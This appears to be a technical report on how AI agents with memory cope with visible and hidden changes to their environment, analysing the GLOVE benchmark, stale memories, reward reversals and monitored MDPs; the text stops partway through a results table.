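# Visible and hidden environment changes in benchmarks for AI agents

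## What an agent can see when its environment changes

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses an action and observes the result. In many recent agents, a large language model, a system that predicts text, chooses the action. Some of these agents also have a memory, where they store records of past tasks. Before the next decision, they add the most relevant records to the text that the model reads. This works as long as the surroundings still behave as they did when the agent made the record. But a web shop may have moved a button since then, or a user's preferences may have changed, and nothing in the record shows that it is out of date.

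Researchers now deliberately build environment changes into benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing agents. Some distinguish changes the agent can observe, such as a moved obstacle, from changes that alter only the rewards and leave the screen the same. This distinction conflates which part of the environment changed with when the agent could first notice the change.

### Acting, observing and remembering

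The usual model of an agent at work is the Markov decision process. In the notation of *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020), the environment is in state s and the agent takes action a. A transition rule gives the probabilities P(s, a, ·), from which the environment draws the next state s′. A reward rule then gives the agent the reward R(s, a, s′), a number that measures how well it did.

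An agent receives an observation, which can contain less information than the environment's state. In Frozen Lake, a small game that many researchers use as a test bed, a character must cross a sheet of ice to a goal without falling into a hole. The Farama Foundation's documentation page *Frozen Lake* describes the standard version, in which the observation is a single whole number that encodes the player's position. The number doesn't include the locations of the holes, so an agent that receives only this number finds a hole by stepping into it.

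The standard model also assumes that the transition and reward rules never change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory text, lists user behaviour, network traffic and weather among the things that break this assumption in real systems. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" when the probabilities of what an agent meets differ between periods. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) use it in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* for a change in the mix of tasks. They sorted an agent's test questions into three clusters and presented one cluster after another. No stored answer became false, though many became less relevant. The shifts that matter here are those in which the same action in the same situation begins to have different results.

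Most agents with memory follow a pattern that Xiong and colleagues describe. The agent compares the new task with the stored ones, fetches the few most similar records, and uses them as worked examples. *GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) calls the store of records an experience bank and writes each record as a triple (s, a, s′) of the situation, the action, and the outcome that the agent observed. The bank keeps duplicates, so an outcome seen nine times weighs more than one seen once.

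### A grid with two goals

In one example, an agent moves across a sheet of ice with two rows of five tiles. It starts in the middle of the bottom row, at row 2, column 3. A goal at the left end of that row is worth 1 point, and a goal at the right end is worth half a point. The only hole is in the top row at column 2. The agent explores this unchanged version, called the source environment, and stores six records in its memory.

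The grid can now change in one of two ways. The hole can move down one tile, onto the direct path to the left goal, or the goals can swap value while the map stays the same.

| Stored record | After the hole moves | After the goals swap value |
|---|---|---|
| 1. From (2,3), left: arrive at (2,2), ice | False: (2,2) is a hole | True |
| 2. From (2,2), left: arrive at the left goal, 1 point | Untestable: nobody can stand on (2,2) | False in the points only: it pays 0.5 |
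| 3. From (2,3), right: arrive at (2,4), ice | True | True |
| 4. From (2,4), right: arrive at the right goal, 0.5 points | True | False in the points only: it pays 1 |
| 5. From (2,3), up: arrive at (1,3), ice | True | True |
| 6. From (1,3), left: fall into the hole at (1,2) | False: (1,2) is ice | True |

A stale memory is a record that was true when the agent made it but is now false. An agent can notice a change in one place and still have a stale memory of another. Moving the hole, for example, makes records 1 and 6 stale. The agent discovers that record 1 is false the next time it walks its usual route. Record 6 is a warning about a tile, and an agent that heeds it never learns that the tile is now safe. The left goal is still the better one, and the agent can still reach it by going up, left, left and down. But an agent that corrects record 1 and keeps record 6 will settle for the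 half point on the right.

The swap is a reward reversal, in which the best option becomes the worse one and another becomes best. Here the false records are at the far ends of the two paths, but the agent chooses at the start, where records 1 and 3 are both still correct. It chooses wrongly because it links record 1 to record 2 and concludes that left leads to the full point. Yin and Du's agents also link records this way. Yin and Du print a prompt from their own two-goal lake that shows two remembered moves, each with the resulting position and the highest score that the path can bring. After a swap, the positions are still correct but the scores are wrong.

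Van Seijen and colleagues built a test with nearly the same design years before anyone gave language-model agents an experience bank. One goal gives a reward of 4 in the first task and 1 in the second, the other gives 2 in both, and every move has the same effect in both tasks. They let the learner experience the new reward only near the first goal, then measured how soon it began to choose the other goal from the middle of the map. They were studying learning methods that plan with a model of the environment, but the difficulty is the same as in the table, because the learner observes the change in one place and has to revise a decision it makes elsewhere.

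### Explicit and hidden drift

GLOVE, short for Global Verifier, is a module that checks an agent's memories against fresh outcomes, and Yin and Du tested it under both kinds of change. Their formal starting point is the response distribution, written Q_t(· | s, a): the probabilities, at time t, of the observable outcomes that follow action a in situation s. A drift matters to memory if, for at least one stored record, the response distribution now differs from the one that held when the agent made the record:

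Q_then(· | s, a) ≠ Q_now(· | s, a)

A change somewhere the agent never visited does not count, since no record refers to it. The condition covers both versions of the grid only if the reward is part of the outcome, because the triple (s, a, s′) has no separate place for a reward. In Yin and Du's lake, a swapped reward enters the bank only because the recorded state includes the amount of gold collected, 0.5 or 1.

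Within this condition they distinguish explicit from implicit drift, and they define both twice, in slightly different words. In their problem statement, explicit drift changes the observable outcome of a transition, for example through a new interface or map. Implicit drift may leave the visible transition similar but change its consequence for the task, as when rewards reverse or a user's preference shifts. In the description of their experiments, explicit drift means observable structural changes, including altered layouts and transition dynamics. Implicit drift there means changes in hidden task logic that the immediate state description does not reveal, such as reward reversals and "hidden transition rules".

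The two wordings lead to the same classification for the grid, but to different ones for a change in a movement rule that no screen displays. Such a change is explicit under the first wording, because the next state comes out differently, but implicit under the second, because the state description gives no hint of it beforehand. Yin and Du's own benchmark includes such a case, in which a car must build up momentum to climb out of a valley and the change weakens its engine. The agent reads only position and velocity, so it cannot detect the weaker engine until it tries to accelerate. Yin and Du classify this change as explicit drift.

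In this report, explicit drift is a change the agent can observe, either before it acts or in the next state after it acts. Hidden drift, which Yin and Du call implicit drift, is a change in task logic that leaves the observations unchanged and shows only in reward or later feedback. Under these definitions, the weak engine is explicit drift, as Yin and Du also classify it. A hidden transition rule is explicit too, because its effect shows in the next state, but this differs from their second wording.

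Older work on changing environments mostly sorted changes by the part that changes. The review *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists changes to the reward function, the transition dynamics, or both, and less commonly to the set of actions or the observation function. *Goal-oriented inference of environment from redundant observations* (2023) tests changes to rewards and transitions separately, starting from the same base environment. One condition reverses the reward rule every 5,000 trials and holds the transitions fixed, and another alternates the transitions and holds the reward rule fixed. This design shows which part of the environment caused a failure. Whether the agent could have seen the change coming is a separate question, and a benchmark that pairs "moved obstacle" with "swapped reward" varies both this and the part that changes.

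### When a change first shows

It helps to sort changes into four cases by when the agent could first notice them. This sorting is this report's interpretation. Yin and Du do not use it, and the benchmarks below have their own labels.

Some changes are **visible before the agent acts**, because its current observation already conflicts with its memory. In *When Memory Lies* (2026), a study of agents that read images as well as text, the agent can see every cell of a changed grid while its written notes still describe the old one. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) renamed a field in a calendar tool, and the new name appeared in the tool definition that the agent received before its call. In both cases, the agent can detect the change by comparing what it reads now with what it remembers, without running an experiment.

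**Visible in the next state.** The agent takes the same action as before and gets a different result. The weak engine is an example, and so is a moved hole if the agent sees its own position but not the map. *EvoBelief* (2026) includes a locked door and three keys. The blue key opens the door for twenty episodes, and then, without notice, only the green one does. The section describing the switch is titled "hidden dynamics drift", but this is explicit drift by the definitions above, because the door stays locked the first time the agent tries the blue key after the switch.

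Some changes are **visible only in reward or later feedback**. Actions lead to the same states as before, and only the rewards differ. The swapped goals are the clearest example. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) has a less clear-cut one, in which the agent picks one of four actions for each case in a series. Partway through, the hidden scoring rule changes, with one relevant factor replaced and the direction of another reversed. The agent can detect this only from its scores, either on the assigned cases or on test cases it makes up. In *TEPA* (2026), the visible context stays similar, but the system starts accepting a different tool for one type of file. A second type of file, for which nothing changes, serves as a control.

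**Visible nowhere.** The task has changed, but no signal of the change reaches the agent. This can happen when rewards exist but the agent isn't shown them. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a human supervisor who gives rewards and then leaves the room. The task is the same, and she would give the same rewards if she were present, but the agent no longer receives them. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) distinguishes this from sparse rewards, where the agent observes every reward but most are zero. If the two goals swap value while the supervisor is out, the agent keeps walking left and loses half a point each time. Yin and Du's condition would not count this as drift, because their response distribution covers only observable outcomes. They acknowledge as a limitation that no method that learns from experience can detect a drift that alters neither the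 interaction nor any feedback.

The same physical change can be visible or hidden, depending on what the agent observes. An agent that sees the whole map can see that a hole has moved before it acts, while one that sees only its own position has to move before it can detect the change. If each goal's value is printed on its tile, a swap of those values is as visible as a moved wall. A description of the change alone, such as "the rewards were reversed", is therefore not enough to tell whether the agent can see it.

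A designer can also make a hidden change visible by announcing it. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for changing environments, has this option built in. In its version of the frozen lake, the ice grows more slippery, so a step is less likely to go in the intended direction. The experimenter can leave the agent to find this out from its own slips, send it a yes-or-no flag that something has changed, or also tell it the size of the change. Keplinger and colleagues ask four questions about any such environment: what changes, how it changes, whether the agent can detect the change, and whether it can know the new value. These questions come closest to the sorting used here because they separate the change from the agent's knowledge of it.

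### What memory adds to the risk

After an environment changes, an agent with memory can do worse than one without it. In the two-goal grid, an agent without memory that picks a goal by coin toss earns an average of 0.75 points per attempt, both before and after the swap. An agent that follows its records earns 1 point per attempt before the swap, then 0.5 until it corrects them. Even if it never corrects them, it earns more than the agent without memory over the whole run if fewer than half of its attempts come after the swap.

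There is evidence that language-model agents rely on their records in this way. Xiong and colleagues studied three agents, one each for querying health records, driving and detecting network intrusions. They found that the more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, which they call experience-following. They did not reverse any rewards, so applying this finding to hidden drift is an inference, though a fairly direct one. Under hidden drift the agent's observation is the same as before, so the stale record matches as well as it ever did, and copying it still appears to be right. In a test with software tools whose documentation left out what certain values meant, Xu and colleagues measured success rates of 63% with no experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with experience from before the change.

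The two versions of the grid also differ in how the failure looks to an observer. An agent that repeats its old route after the hole has moved falls in and earns nothing. An agent that repeats its route after the swap still reaches a goal and earns a positive reward, so a count of arrivals would not reveal the failure. An observer has to compare the half point it earns now with the full point the same route used to earn. The agent can detect the change only by making the same comparison, using its own outdated record of the full point.

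## Which changes can be detected in principle

An agent that isn't told about a change can detect it only by comparing what it observes now with what it recorded earlier. This comparison can fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. The simplest reason is that the record leaves out the thing that changed.

### What a record contains

Yin and Du's condition is that the response distribution has changed since the agent made the record. A new reward can meet this condition only if the recorded outcome includes the reward. In the frozen lake, the outcome includes it because each state has a "gold_collected" field alongside the position and tile type.

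Yin and Du print a state for their web shop that contains only the page's text and address. They write that the check also covers the reward that comes with an outcome, and that their notation omits extra data attached to each record, so the shop's reward is presumably stored in that data. A memory built only from the printed state could not detect a change in reward.

The condition also depends on what counts as the same situation. GLOVE compares a new outcome only with records that have the same action and a matching state. If it finds none, it treats the step as new exploration, so no contradiction can arise. If each state included a drawing of the whole map, moving a hole would make every state new. Strictly speaking, no old record would be false, because each describes a map that no longer exists. If the state includes only the position and tile, moving the hole gives an old state a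 new outcome, and the old record becomes false. An agent that retrieves records by rough similarity may be misled in either case.

Researchers who study prediction from data streams have older terms for this. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2014) uses "concept drift" mainly for a change over time in the relation between the input data and the quantity to predict. *Tackling virtual and real concept drifts* (Oliveira, Minku and Oliveira, 2021) distinguishes virtual drift, which changes p(x), the mix of inputs, from real drift, which changes p(y|x), the answer that goes with a given input. A spam filter undergoes virtual drift when it begins to receive more mail in Spanish, and real drift when its user stops wanting a newsletter.

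For an agent, x is the situation and action, and y is the outcome. Xiong and colleagues' reordered task clusters were virtual drift, since no stored answer became false. Yin and Du's condition describes real drift, and it covers both explicit and hidden drift as long as y includes the reward. The older distinction therefore doesn't separate a moved hole from a swapped goal, but it does affect how an agent should respond. Oliveira and colleagues warn that methods designed for real drift may work poorly on virtual drift, because the correct boundaries between classes have not moved. Similarly, an agent that clears its memory whenever its tasks look unfamiliar would discard records that are still true.

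### Changes that leave no trace

Yin and Du don't explain why a drift that alters neither the interaction nor any feedback is undetectable, but comparing the same agent in two worlds shows the reason. In the first world, nothing has changed. In the second, two goals have swapped value, but the agent never sees its rewards. The agent's first observation has the same probabilities in both worlds, so its first action does too, and so does the next observation. The same holds at every later step, so each possible history has the same probability in both worlds. The agent can base an alarm only on its history, so an alarm is also equally likely in both. A detector that caught 90% of such changes would therefore also raise an alarm 90% of the time when nothing had changed.

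An agent can't detect some changes even with a better model or a longer run. It needs outside information, such as the change flag in NS-Gym or advance knowledge that the goals swap at noon.

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) formally models rewards that exist but may not reach the agent. The environment produces a reward at every step, and a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent observes the true reward, an altered one, or the symbol ⊥ for "unobservable reward". The monitor has its own states and actions, so a sensor can be on or off, and the agent may be able to switch it on. Rewards hidden from the agent still count towards its total.

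An agent can misread ⊥ even when nothing has changed. Parisi and colleagues describe three places, A, B and C. The best option is to go back and forth between B and C, for a net reward of zero. A round trip between A and B earns 2 on one leg and loses 10 on the other, for a net loss of 8. An agent that treats ⊥ as zero learns to request monitoring only on the leg that earns 2, and concludes that the whole trip earns 2. The same mistake would produce false alarms about drift. If a goal used to give 1 point and now shows nothing, its value may have fallen to zero or the monitor may be off, and a record has to distinguish the two.

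Parisi and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the best policy under three conditions. The agent must be able to get from any combination of environment and monitor states to any other. Unlimited exploration must eventually reveal the reward for every situation and action. Any reward the monitor shows must be the true one. These conditions are sufficient, but Parisi and colleagues leave open whether all are necessary.

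Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, call a problem solvable if at least one policy is optimal for all the reward functions that the agent can't tell apart. A problem is unsolvable in this sense if two goals may have swapped values and the agent never sees their rewards. Its observations would be the same whichever goal had the higher reward, and no policy is optimal in both cases. The problem becomes solvable if the agent can press a button that makes rewards visible, as in an example from *Beyond Optimism*, but the agent has to make a detour that gives no reward in itself.

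The proof also assumes that the reward rule never changes. Its algorithm keeps a running average of the rewards seen for each situation and action, and uses that average whenever the monitor shows nothing. If the rule changes, the average can be out of date. Suppose the left goal gave 1 point on each of a hundred visits and gives 0.5 from then on. Its average falls towards 0.5 but never reaches it, so an agent that remembers an average of 0.5 for the right goal and always chooses the option with the higher average never switches.

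### Changes in places the agent avoids

The argument about the two worlds concerns the histories that an agent collects. A change can be obvious from one tile and still leave an agent's history untouched because the agent never goes there. Predictors in the usual concept-drift setting don't have this problem because they eventually learn the right answer to each case, whatever they predicted, whereas an agent sees only the outcome of the action it took.

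Around 1990, Richard Sutton used two mazes that illustrate the difference. In the blocking maze, the agent learns a short route to the goal through a gap in a wall. The gap then closes and another opens at the far end of the wall. The agent runs into the closed gap, so it finds out that something has changed without looking for it. In the shortcut maze, the agent learns a long route, and then a shorter one opens while the long one still works. Because nothing on the long route has changed, an agent that always takes its best known path collects the same history as in an unchanged maze and can't notice the shortcut.

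Sutton's learner Dyna-Q builds a model of the maze from experience and plans with it. A variant, Dyna-Q+, adds a bonus to actions it hasn't tried for a long time. In textbooks, the bonus is usually κ√τ, where τ is the number of steps since the last try and κ sets the bonus's size. The bonus eventually makes the agent return to places it wouldn't visit based on its model alone. Those steps are wasted if nothing there has changed.

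The bonus doesn't guarantee quick recovery either. Yin and Du ran both learners on the frozen lake as a side comparison. After a small change to the map, Dyna-Q succeeded in 90% of attempts and Dyna-Q+ in 80%. After a larger change, Dyna-Q succeeded in 27% and Dyna-Q+ in 21%. Dyna-Q had reached only 20% before that change, so its 27% is weak evidence of how well it adapted. Dyna-Q+ fell from 52% to 21%, though its results varied widely.

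Like the shortcut, hidden drift can improve an option that the agent never tries. In the two-goal grid, suppose the right goal rises from half a point to 2 points while the left goal still pays 1. An agent that always goes left sees no change. A full reward reversal is easier to detect, because the left goal also drops to half a point and the agent discovers this on its usual route. Its memory then shows half a point in both directions, and it has to go right to discover that the right goal now pays 1. In a run that Yin and Du describe, an agent in this situation began to explore again and eventually reached the other goal.

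An agent has to go to the place that changed to notice the change, unless the change is visible before it acts. An outdated warning about a hole can keep the agent away, and Yin and Du found agents stuck in this way.

### What noise costs

If outcomes are deterministic, every matching record shows the same outcome, so a single visit with a different outcome proves that something has changed. If outcomes vary by chance, one odd result proves little. GLOVE therefore calculates the share of matching records that show the new outcome, and treats the outcome as surprising if that share is below a threshold ε. It starts checking only after several surprises in a row for the same situation and action, and one unsurprising outcome resets the count.

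Yin and Du's first theorem limits how far a share in memory can stray from the true probability. It assumes that the n matching records are independent draws from a response distribution that stayed fixed while the agent collected them. Then, for any given outcome, the share differs from the true probability by at most

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 20 records and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.30. An outcome that makes up 60% of the records could have a true probability anywhere from 30% to 90%. Reducing the margin to 0.10 takes 185 records.

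The theorem limits false alarms, not missed changes, although the paper presents it as a detection guarantee. If ε is 0.1 and memory holds 20 matching records, the theorem ensures that an outcome with a true probability of at least 0.40 has at most a 5% chance of counting as surprising. It doesn't show how likely an alarm is after a change, because it assumes that no change has occurred.

The surprise rule can miss a large change completely. Suppose an option wins 80% of the time, so about a fifth of its records are losses, and then its win chance falls to 20%. With ε at 0.1, a loss is never surprising, however many occur in a row. With ε at 0.25, every loss is surprising, and the rule works well if the agent starts checking after three losses in a row. The chance that three consecutive visits all end in losses is 0.8% before the change and 51% after it. But choosing 0.25 requires knowing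 roughly how noisy the option was.

The second theorem concerns how many times the agent has to repeat an action to measure the new response distribution. This is probing, acting in order to test whether a stored experience still holds. If there are K possible outcomes, a sufficient number of trials is

α ≥ 2(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

Here ε is the total error the agent will tolerate across all outcomes, not the surprise threshold. With two outcomes, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the agent needs 220 trials to estimate each probability to within 0.1. If the outcome is deterministic, it needs only one trial. Each further possible outcome adds about 35 trials, and halving the error quadruples the total. The theorem assumes that the agent can return to the same situation each time, the trials are independent, and the environment doesn't change again during them.

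The figure of 220 trials is cautious. The inequality behind the first theorem gives 185 for the same precision, and the standard normal approximation gives about 60 when the true win chance is 0.8. Even 60 trials would be expensive if each one were a purchase. Often, though, the agent only has to decide which option is now better, so it doesn't need to measure the new probabilities.

### A noisy reversal, step by step

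Suppose two options have win chances of 0.8 and 0.2, and these chances may have swapped. An ideal observer, one that makes the best possible use of the evidence, keeps choosing the formerly better option. A loss has probability 0.8 if the chances have swapped and 0.2 if they haven't, so each loss multiplies the odds of a swap by 4, and each win divides them by 4. Suppose the observer starts with odds of 1 to 15, a probability of 1 in 16. One possible sequence follows.

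| Trial | Result on the old option | Odds of a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 to 15 |
| 1 | Loss | 4 to 15 |
| 2 | Loss | 16 to 15 |
| 3 | Win | 4 to 15 |
| 4 | Loss | 16 to 15 |
| 5 | Loss | 64 to 15 |
| 6 | Loss | 256 to 15, about 17 to 1 |

A win cancels a loss, so only losses minus wins matters. To pass odds of 10 to 1, the observer needs four more losses than wins. After a reversal, this lead grows by 0.6 per trial on average, so it takes an average of 6.7 trials to reach four. About two-thirds of runs take six trials or fewer, and about one in ten takes more than ten. If no reversal has happened, only 1 run in 256 ever reaches a lead of four.

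An agent that only has to choose the better option doesn't need to wait that long. It should switch once a reversal is more likely than not, which here happens at a lead of two, reached after 3.3 trials on average.

The win chances come from *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), in which language models mostly stayed with the old option longer than human players did. The paper's task is harder than the case in the calculation, partly because it has a third state, in which both options win half the time. A loss multiplies the odds of a full reversal against this tie by only 1.6, and an average trial after a reversal provides less than a quarter as much evidence for telling the two apart as it does for telling a reversal from no change. The calculation also assumes that the swap happened either before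 the first trial or not at all. In the task, the state changes once the player has picked the better option in at least 7 of the last 10 trials, or after 16 trials otherwise, so the player's choices affect the timing.

The ideal observer also knows the exact win chances and has a reasonable estimate of how likely a reversal is. Wang, Ward and Zhang warned the models in the prompt that the better option might change several times. An agent with no such warning might start with odds of 1 to 1,000 for a reversal. It would then need a lead of seven, which takes almost 12 trials on average.

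### When old rules return

The observer above is deciding between two complete sets of rules. *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, by Choi, Yeung and Zhang, proposed a general model of this kind in the late 1990s, the hidden-mode Markov decision process. The environment has a few modes, each with its own transition and reward rules. The agent sees the state but not the mode, and the mode changes at random, regardless of what the agent does. Their example is a lift system with a morning rush, an evening rush and quiet hours. The controller has to infer the mode from when and where people call the lift.

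The model covers hidden drift because it allows modes that differ only in their rewards, but the method Choi and colleagues use to infer the mode cannot detect such drift. It uses only state transitions, so it cannot distinguish two modes with the same transitions, just as a memory that stores only positions cannot reveal a swapped goal. This limitation did not affect their traffic-light test, where the modes differed in how often cars arrived from each side and the state showed whether cars were waiting. To detect a reward reversal, the method would also have to account for how likely each observed reward is under each mode.

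They also point out that learning is impossible if the environment changes without any regularity. In that case, what the agent learns from one trial has no bearing on the next, even if it sees every change clearly. Both of Yin and Du's theorems avoid this case by assuming that the response distribution stays fixed for a while. An agent that needs 220 trials to measure that distribution gains little if the rules change every 50 trials.

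When modes recur, a stale memory can become correct again. Choi and colleagues criticise learners that track only the latest conditions, because they have to start over even when the environment returns to rules they have already learned. GLOVE's standard procedure has a similar weakness, since it replaces contradicted records with fresh outcomes. A lift controller that stored its records by mode could reuse what it had learned about the morning rush once it recognised that the rush had begun, instead of relearning it every day.

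## How the GLOVE benchmark builds visible and hidden changes

Yin and Du tested agents in three existing environments, which they modified so that the rules change partway through. WebShop is a simulated online store where an agent follows written shopping instructions. The other two are Frozen Lake and Mountain Car, a game in which a car has to build momentum to leave a valley. Yin and Du labeled changes "explicit" or "implicit" according to whether they meant an agent to be able to see them. But what an agent sees depends on the text it receives, and in several settings it sees less than the label suggests.

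### Twenty rounds before and after

An agent first builds its memory in the source environment. The environment then changes without notice, and the agent continues the same task with its existing memory. Each phase lasts twenty rounds. The explicit settings have two successive changes, Drift I and Drift II, while the hidden settings have only one. Yin and Du ran this protocol with seven language models, testing each without memory and with four memory designs. The simplest design fetches earlier records of the same state and adds them to the prompt as examples.

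The GLOVE benchmark scores the two kinds of drift differently. For explicit drift it counts successful rounds, so an agent that keeps taking a route that no longer works gets 0%. For hidden drift it counts points, and an agent that never changes its choice still earns some. The two-goal lake gives such an agent half a point per round, or 50 out of 100. In the shop, the published scores fit a rule that gives 0.75 points for an item in the wrong colour. For instance, nineteen rounds at full points and one at 0.75 average out to a score of 98.8, and many agents score exactly 75 after the change. A fall from 100 to 75 in the shop can therefore be as complete a failure to adapt as a fall from 85 to 0 in an explicit setting.

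The table lists the five simulated settings. The last column classifies them by the four cases of visibility introduced earlier, a classification that is not part of the benchmark.

| Setting | Label | What changes | State record | When the change first shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, advertisement page | Explicit | Which button is correct | Page text and address | Next state, most likely |
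| Frozen Lake, moved holes | Explicit | Where the holes are | Position, tile type, gold collected | Next state, unless the prompt shows the holes |
| Mountain Car | Explicit | Engine force | Position and velocity | Next state |
| WebShop, "warm color" | Implicit | Which colour earns the full reward | Page text and address | Reward |
| Frozen Lake, two goals | Implicit | Which goal pays more | Position, tile type, gold collected | Reward, recorded as gold |

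### The button, the holes and the engine

In the explicit WebShop setting, shopping works normally until the agent clicks "Buy Now". The agent then sees an advertisement page that imitates web pages designed to be hard to leave. One button leads to success and a reward of 1, and the others are decoys. The drift changes which button is correct.

The results suggest that the page's text stays the same when the correct button changes, so an agent would have to click the old button and see which page follows to notice the change. The simplest memory design fetches records only for the same state, which here means the page's cleaned-up text and its address. If the text had changed, the old records wouldn't match, and an agent with this memory should do about as well as one without it. But Yin and Du report that after the first change, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B succeeded in half of its rounds without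 memory and in none with it. The old records evidently still matched and pointed to the old button.

Whether moving the holes is a visible or hidden change depends on whether the prompt gives their locations. The standard game shows only the player's position. Yin and Du's agent also learns what type of tile it is on and how much gold it has collected. The Frozen Lake prompts in their paper give the map size, the agent's position and the coordinates of two goals, but not the locations of any holes. However, these prompts come from the hidden setting and contain rows of dots that appear to mark omitted text.

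Yin and Du also call the lake "fully observable", a term that applies even if the agent can't see the holes. In the standard model, the player's position is the entire state, and the holes are part of the rules that determine what a step does.

The agents without memory provide better evidence. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B crossed the original map in all twenty rounds and never crossed either changed map. A fixed route that happened to be safe on the original map would produce this pattern. In the two-goal lake, every model scored zero without memory, before and after the swap. Even the poorer goal is worth half a point, so none ever reached a goal, although the prompt gave the coordinates of both. Agents that could see the holes should have reached one at least occasionally.

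This evidence isn't conclusive, because the model must answer with only an action number, and a model that can't reason in writing may walk into a hole even if the prompt lists it. Printing one prompt from the code that Yin and Du released would show whether it lists the holes. Based on the paper, the agent probably discovers a moved hole by stepping onto a tile and finding that its type has changed.

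Each change in the Mountain Car setting reduces the engine force slightly, so the effect on the car's velocity may be tiny even once it accelerates. In the common version of the game, one push changes the velocity by 0.001. An engine with a tenth less force would change it by 0.0001 less, which is one unit in the last digit of a recorded velocity such as 0.0068. The car also rarely returns to exactly the same position and velocity, so a check against memory would have to use records of nearby states, whose outcomes differ a little even with the same engine force.

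The old advice also remains largely sound with the weaker engine. Pushing in the direction the car is already moving still builds momentum, although it takes more swings. OpenAI's GPT-4o with the simplest memory still reached the hilltop in 90% of rounds after the second change. This drift makes the recorded numbers false, but the recorded action may still be right, whereas changing which button is correct makes the remembered click fail every time.

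### The colour and the two goals

In the hidden WebShop setting, the agent has to buy an item in a "warm color", which means yellow in the source environment and red after the change. The instruction and the interface look the same, so the agent can detect the change only from the reward for its purchase.

The change from yellow to red may favour some models. Qwen3-30B scored 75 before the change and 100 after it, without memory and with every memory design. An agent that took "warm" to mean red all along would get exactly these scores. Memory hardly matters for such an agent, because the change makes its first guess correct. Running the test from red to yellow would show how much a model's score depends on its prior idea of a warm colour.

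A purchase record also has to include enough information about the item's attributes. Yin and Du varied how much of this information the WebShop confirmation state kept. With none, the average reward was 0.41, and GLOVE used about 39 steps per round on checks. With some or all of it, the average reward was 0.68, and the checks took about 1.5 steps. This is probably because, without the attributes, two different purchases look like the same event with different results, so GLOVE would find contradictions even when nothing had changed.

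The hidden Frozen Lake setting is the reward reversal described earlier, with goals worth 1 point and half a point. Yin and Du describe previously safe goals as becoming "traps", a strong word given that reaching one still earns points.

GLOVE's worked example follows one agent through three prompts at the same square: just after the two goals are swapped, after the agent has found that its usual goal now gives a lower reward, and after it has reached the better goal. The best score the agent expects from a step down is 1 in the first prompt, 0.5 in the second and 1 again in the third, while for a step to the right it is 0.5 in all three. The third prompt is therefore identical to the first. This may be a copying error, or both goals may lie beyond the step down, with the routes dividing later. Either way, the example doesn't show the best action at that square reversing. Swapping two goals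 reverses the best action only where the routes to them divide.

The swap also happens whether or not the agent has already found the better goal. With the simplest memory, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.5 before the swap and 100 after it. An agent would score 42.5 by reaching the half-point goal in seventeen of twenty rounds. If the model had settled on that goal, the swap doubled the goal's value, and the model could score 100 by continuing to go there. A higher score after the swap therefore does not by itself show that an agent noticed the change.

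### Two blocks in a maze

Yin and Du also tested GLOVE on a physical robot, JetRover, which had to find a blue block in a cardboard maze. After the robot had formed its memory of the maze, they swapped the blue block with a green one. With what they call static memory, the robot kept returning to the old location. With GLOVE, it detected the mismatch, updated its memory and searched correctly again, even though physical conditions varied in ways irrelevant to the task.

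As in the two-goal lake, two fixed places exchange their value to the agent, but here the agent can see the exchange. The robot must tell blue from green to do the task, so the green block at the old location contradicts its memory as soon as it comes into view. The swap is explicit drift whether or not the robot can see the block from its starting point. If it can, the change is visible before it acts. If walls block the view, the change shows in the next state, after the robot has driven far enough to see round them.

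### What the labels compare

Yin and Du call the exchange of blocks "semantic drift". They use the same term for the changed button, which they classify as explicit, and for the new meaning of "warm color", which they classify as implicit. Their description of explicit drift includes altered "semantic mappings", a phrase that fits the colour change better than the button. A reader therefore can't tell from the word "semantic" which changes an agent can see.

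The definition of implicit drift includes hidden transition rules, and the discussion of the results mentions them too, but both implicit settings change only the reward. The scores for implicit drift are therefore evidence of how agents cope with changed rewards, not with hidden transition rules.

The results tables add another pair of labels, "verifier-visible" and "verifier-hidden". The second label is misleading because GLOVE, the verifier, detects the "hidden" changes by comparing new rewards with recorded ones, so it must have access to the rewards.

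None of the five simulated changes is clearly visible before the agent acts. The explicit changes most likely appear in the next state, and the implicit ones in the reward. The benchmark therefore compares two kinds of feedback, which is a narrower contrast than the one between visible and hidden changes.

The two groups also start from different tasks. Before any change, GPT-4o without memory succeeded in 15% of rounds in the shop with the advertisement page and scored 82.5 in the shop with the "warm color" instruction. Mountain Car has no hidden version. To isolate the effect of visibility, a designer could make the same change in two environments that differ only in whether the agent can see it. For example, two goals could swap values in both environments, with the current values printed on the tiles in only one.

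## What the two kinds of change did to agents with memory

Yin and Du compared agents without memory with four memory designs. The simplest design retrieves past records for the same state. The other three are named after earlier agent systems. MemoryBank gives a record less weight as it ages, following a human forgetting curve. Voyager uses feedback to evaluate and refine its records. Generative Agents has the model reflect on the records it retrieves and draw general insights from them.

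The seven language models are OpenAI's GPT-4o, xAI's Grok-3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B and Qwen2.5-7B. All are older than the leading models of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how often a current model would fail. But the weakness persists, since Xu and colleagues found that outdated experience also misled six models, most of them newer.

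### GPT-4o before and after the changes

The table gives GPT-4o's results without GLOVE's repair module. The first three rows show success rates in percent before any change, after the first change and after the second. The last two rows show scores out of 100 before and after the single hidden change.

| Setting | No memory | Plain retrieval | MemoryBank | Voyager | Generative Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
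| WebShop, advertisement page | 15 → 5 → 0 | 85 → 0 → 0 | 85 → 20 → 20 | 85 → 0 → 0 | 80 → 0 → 0 |
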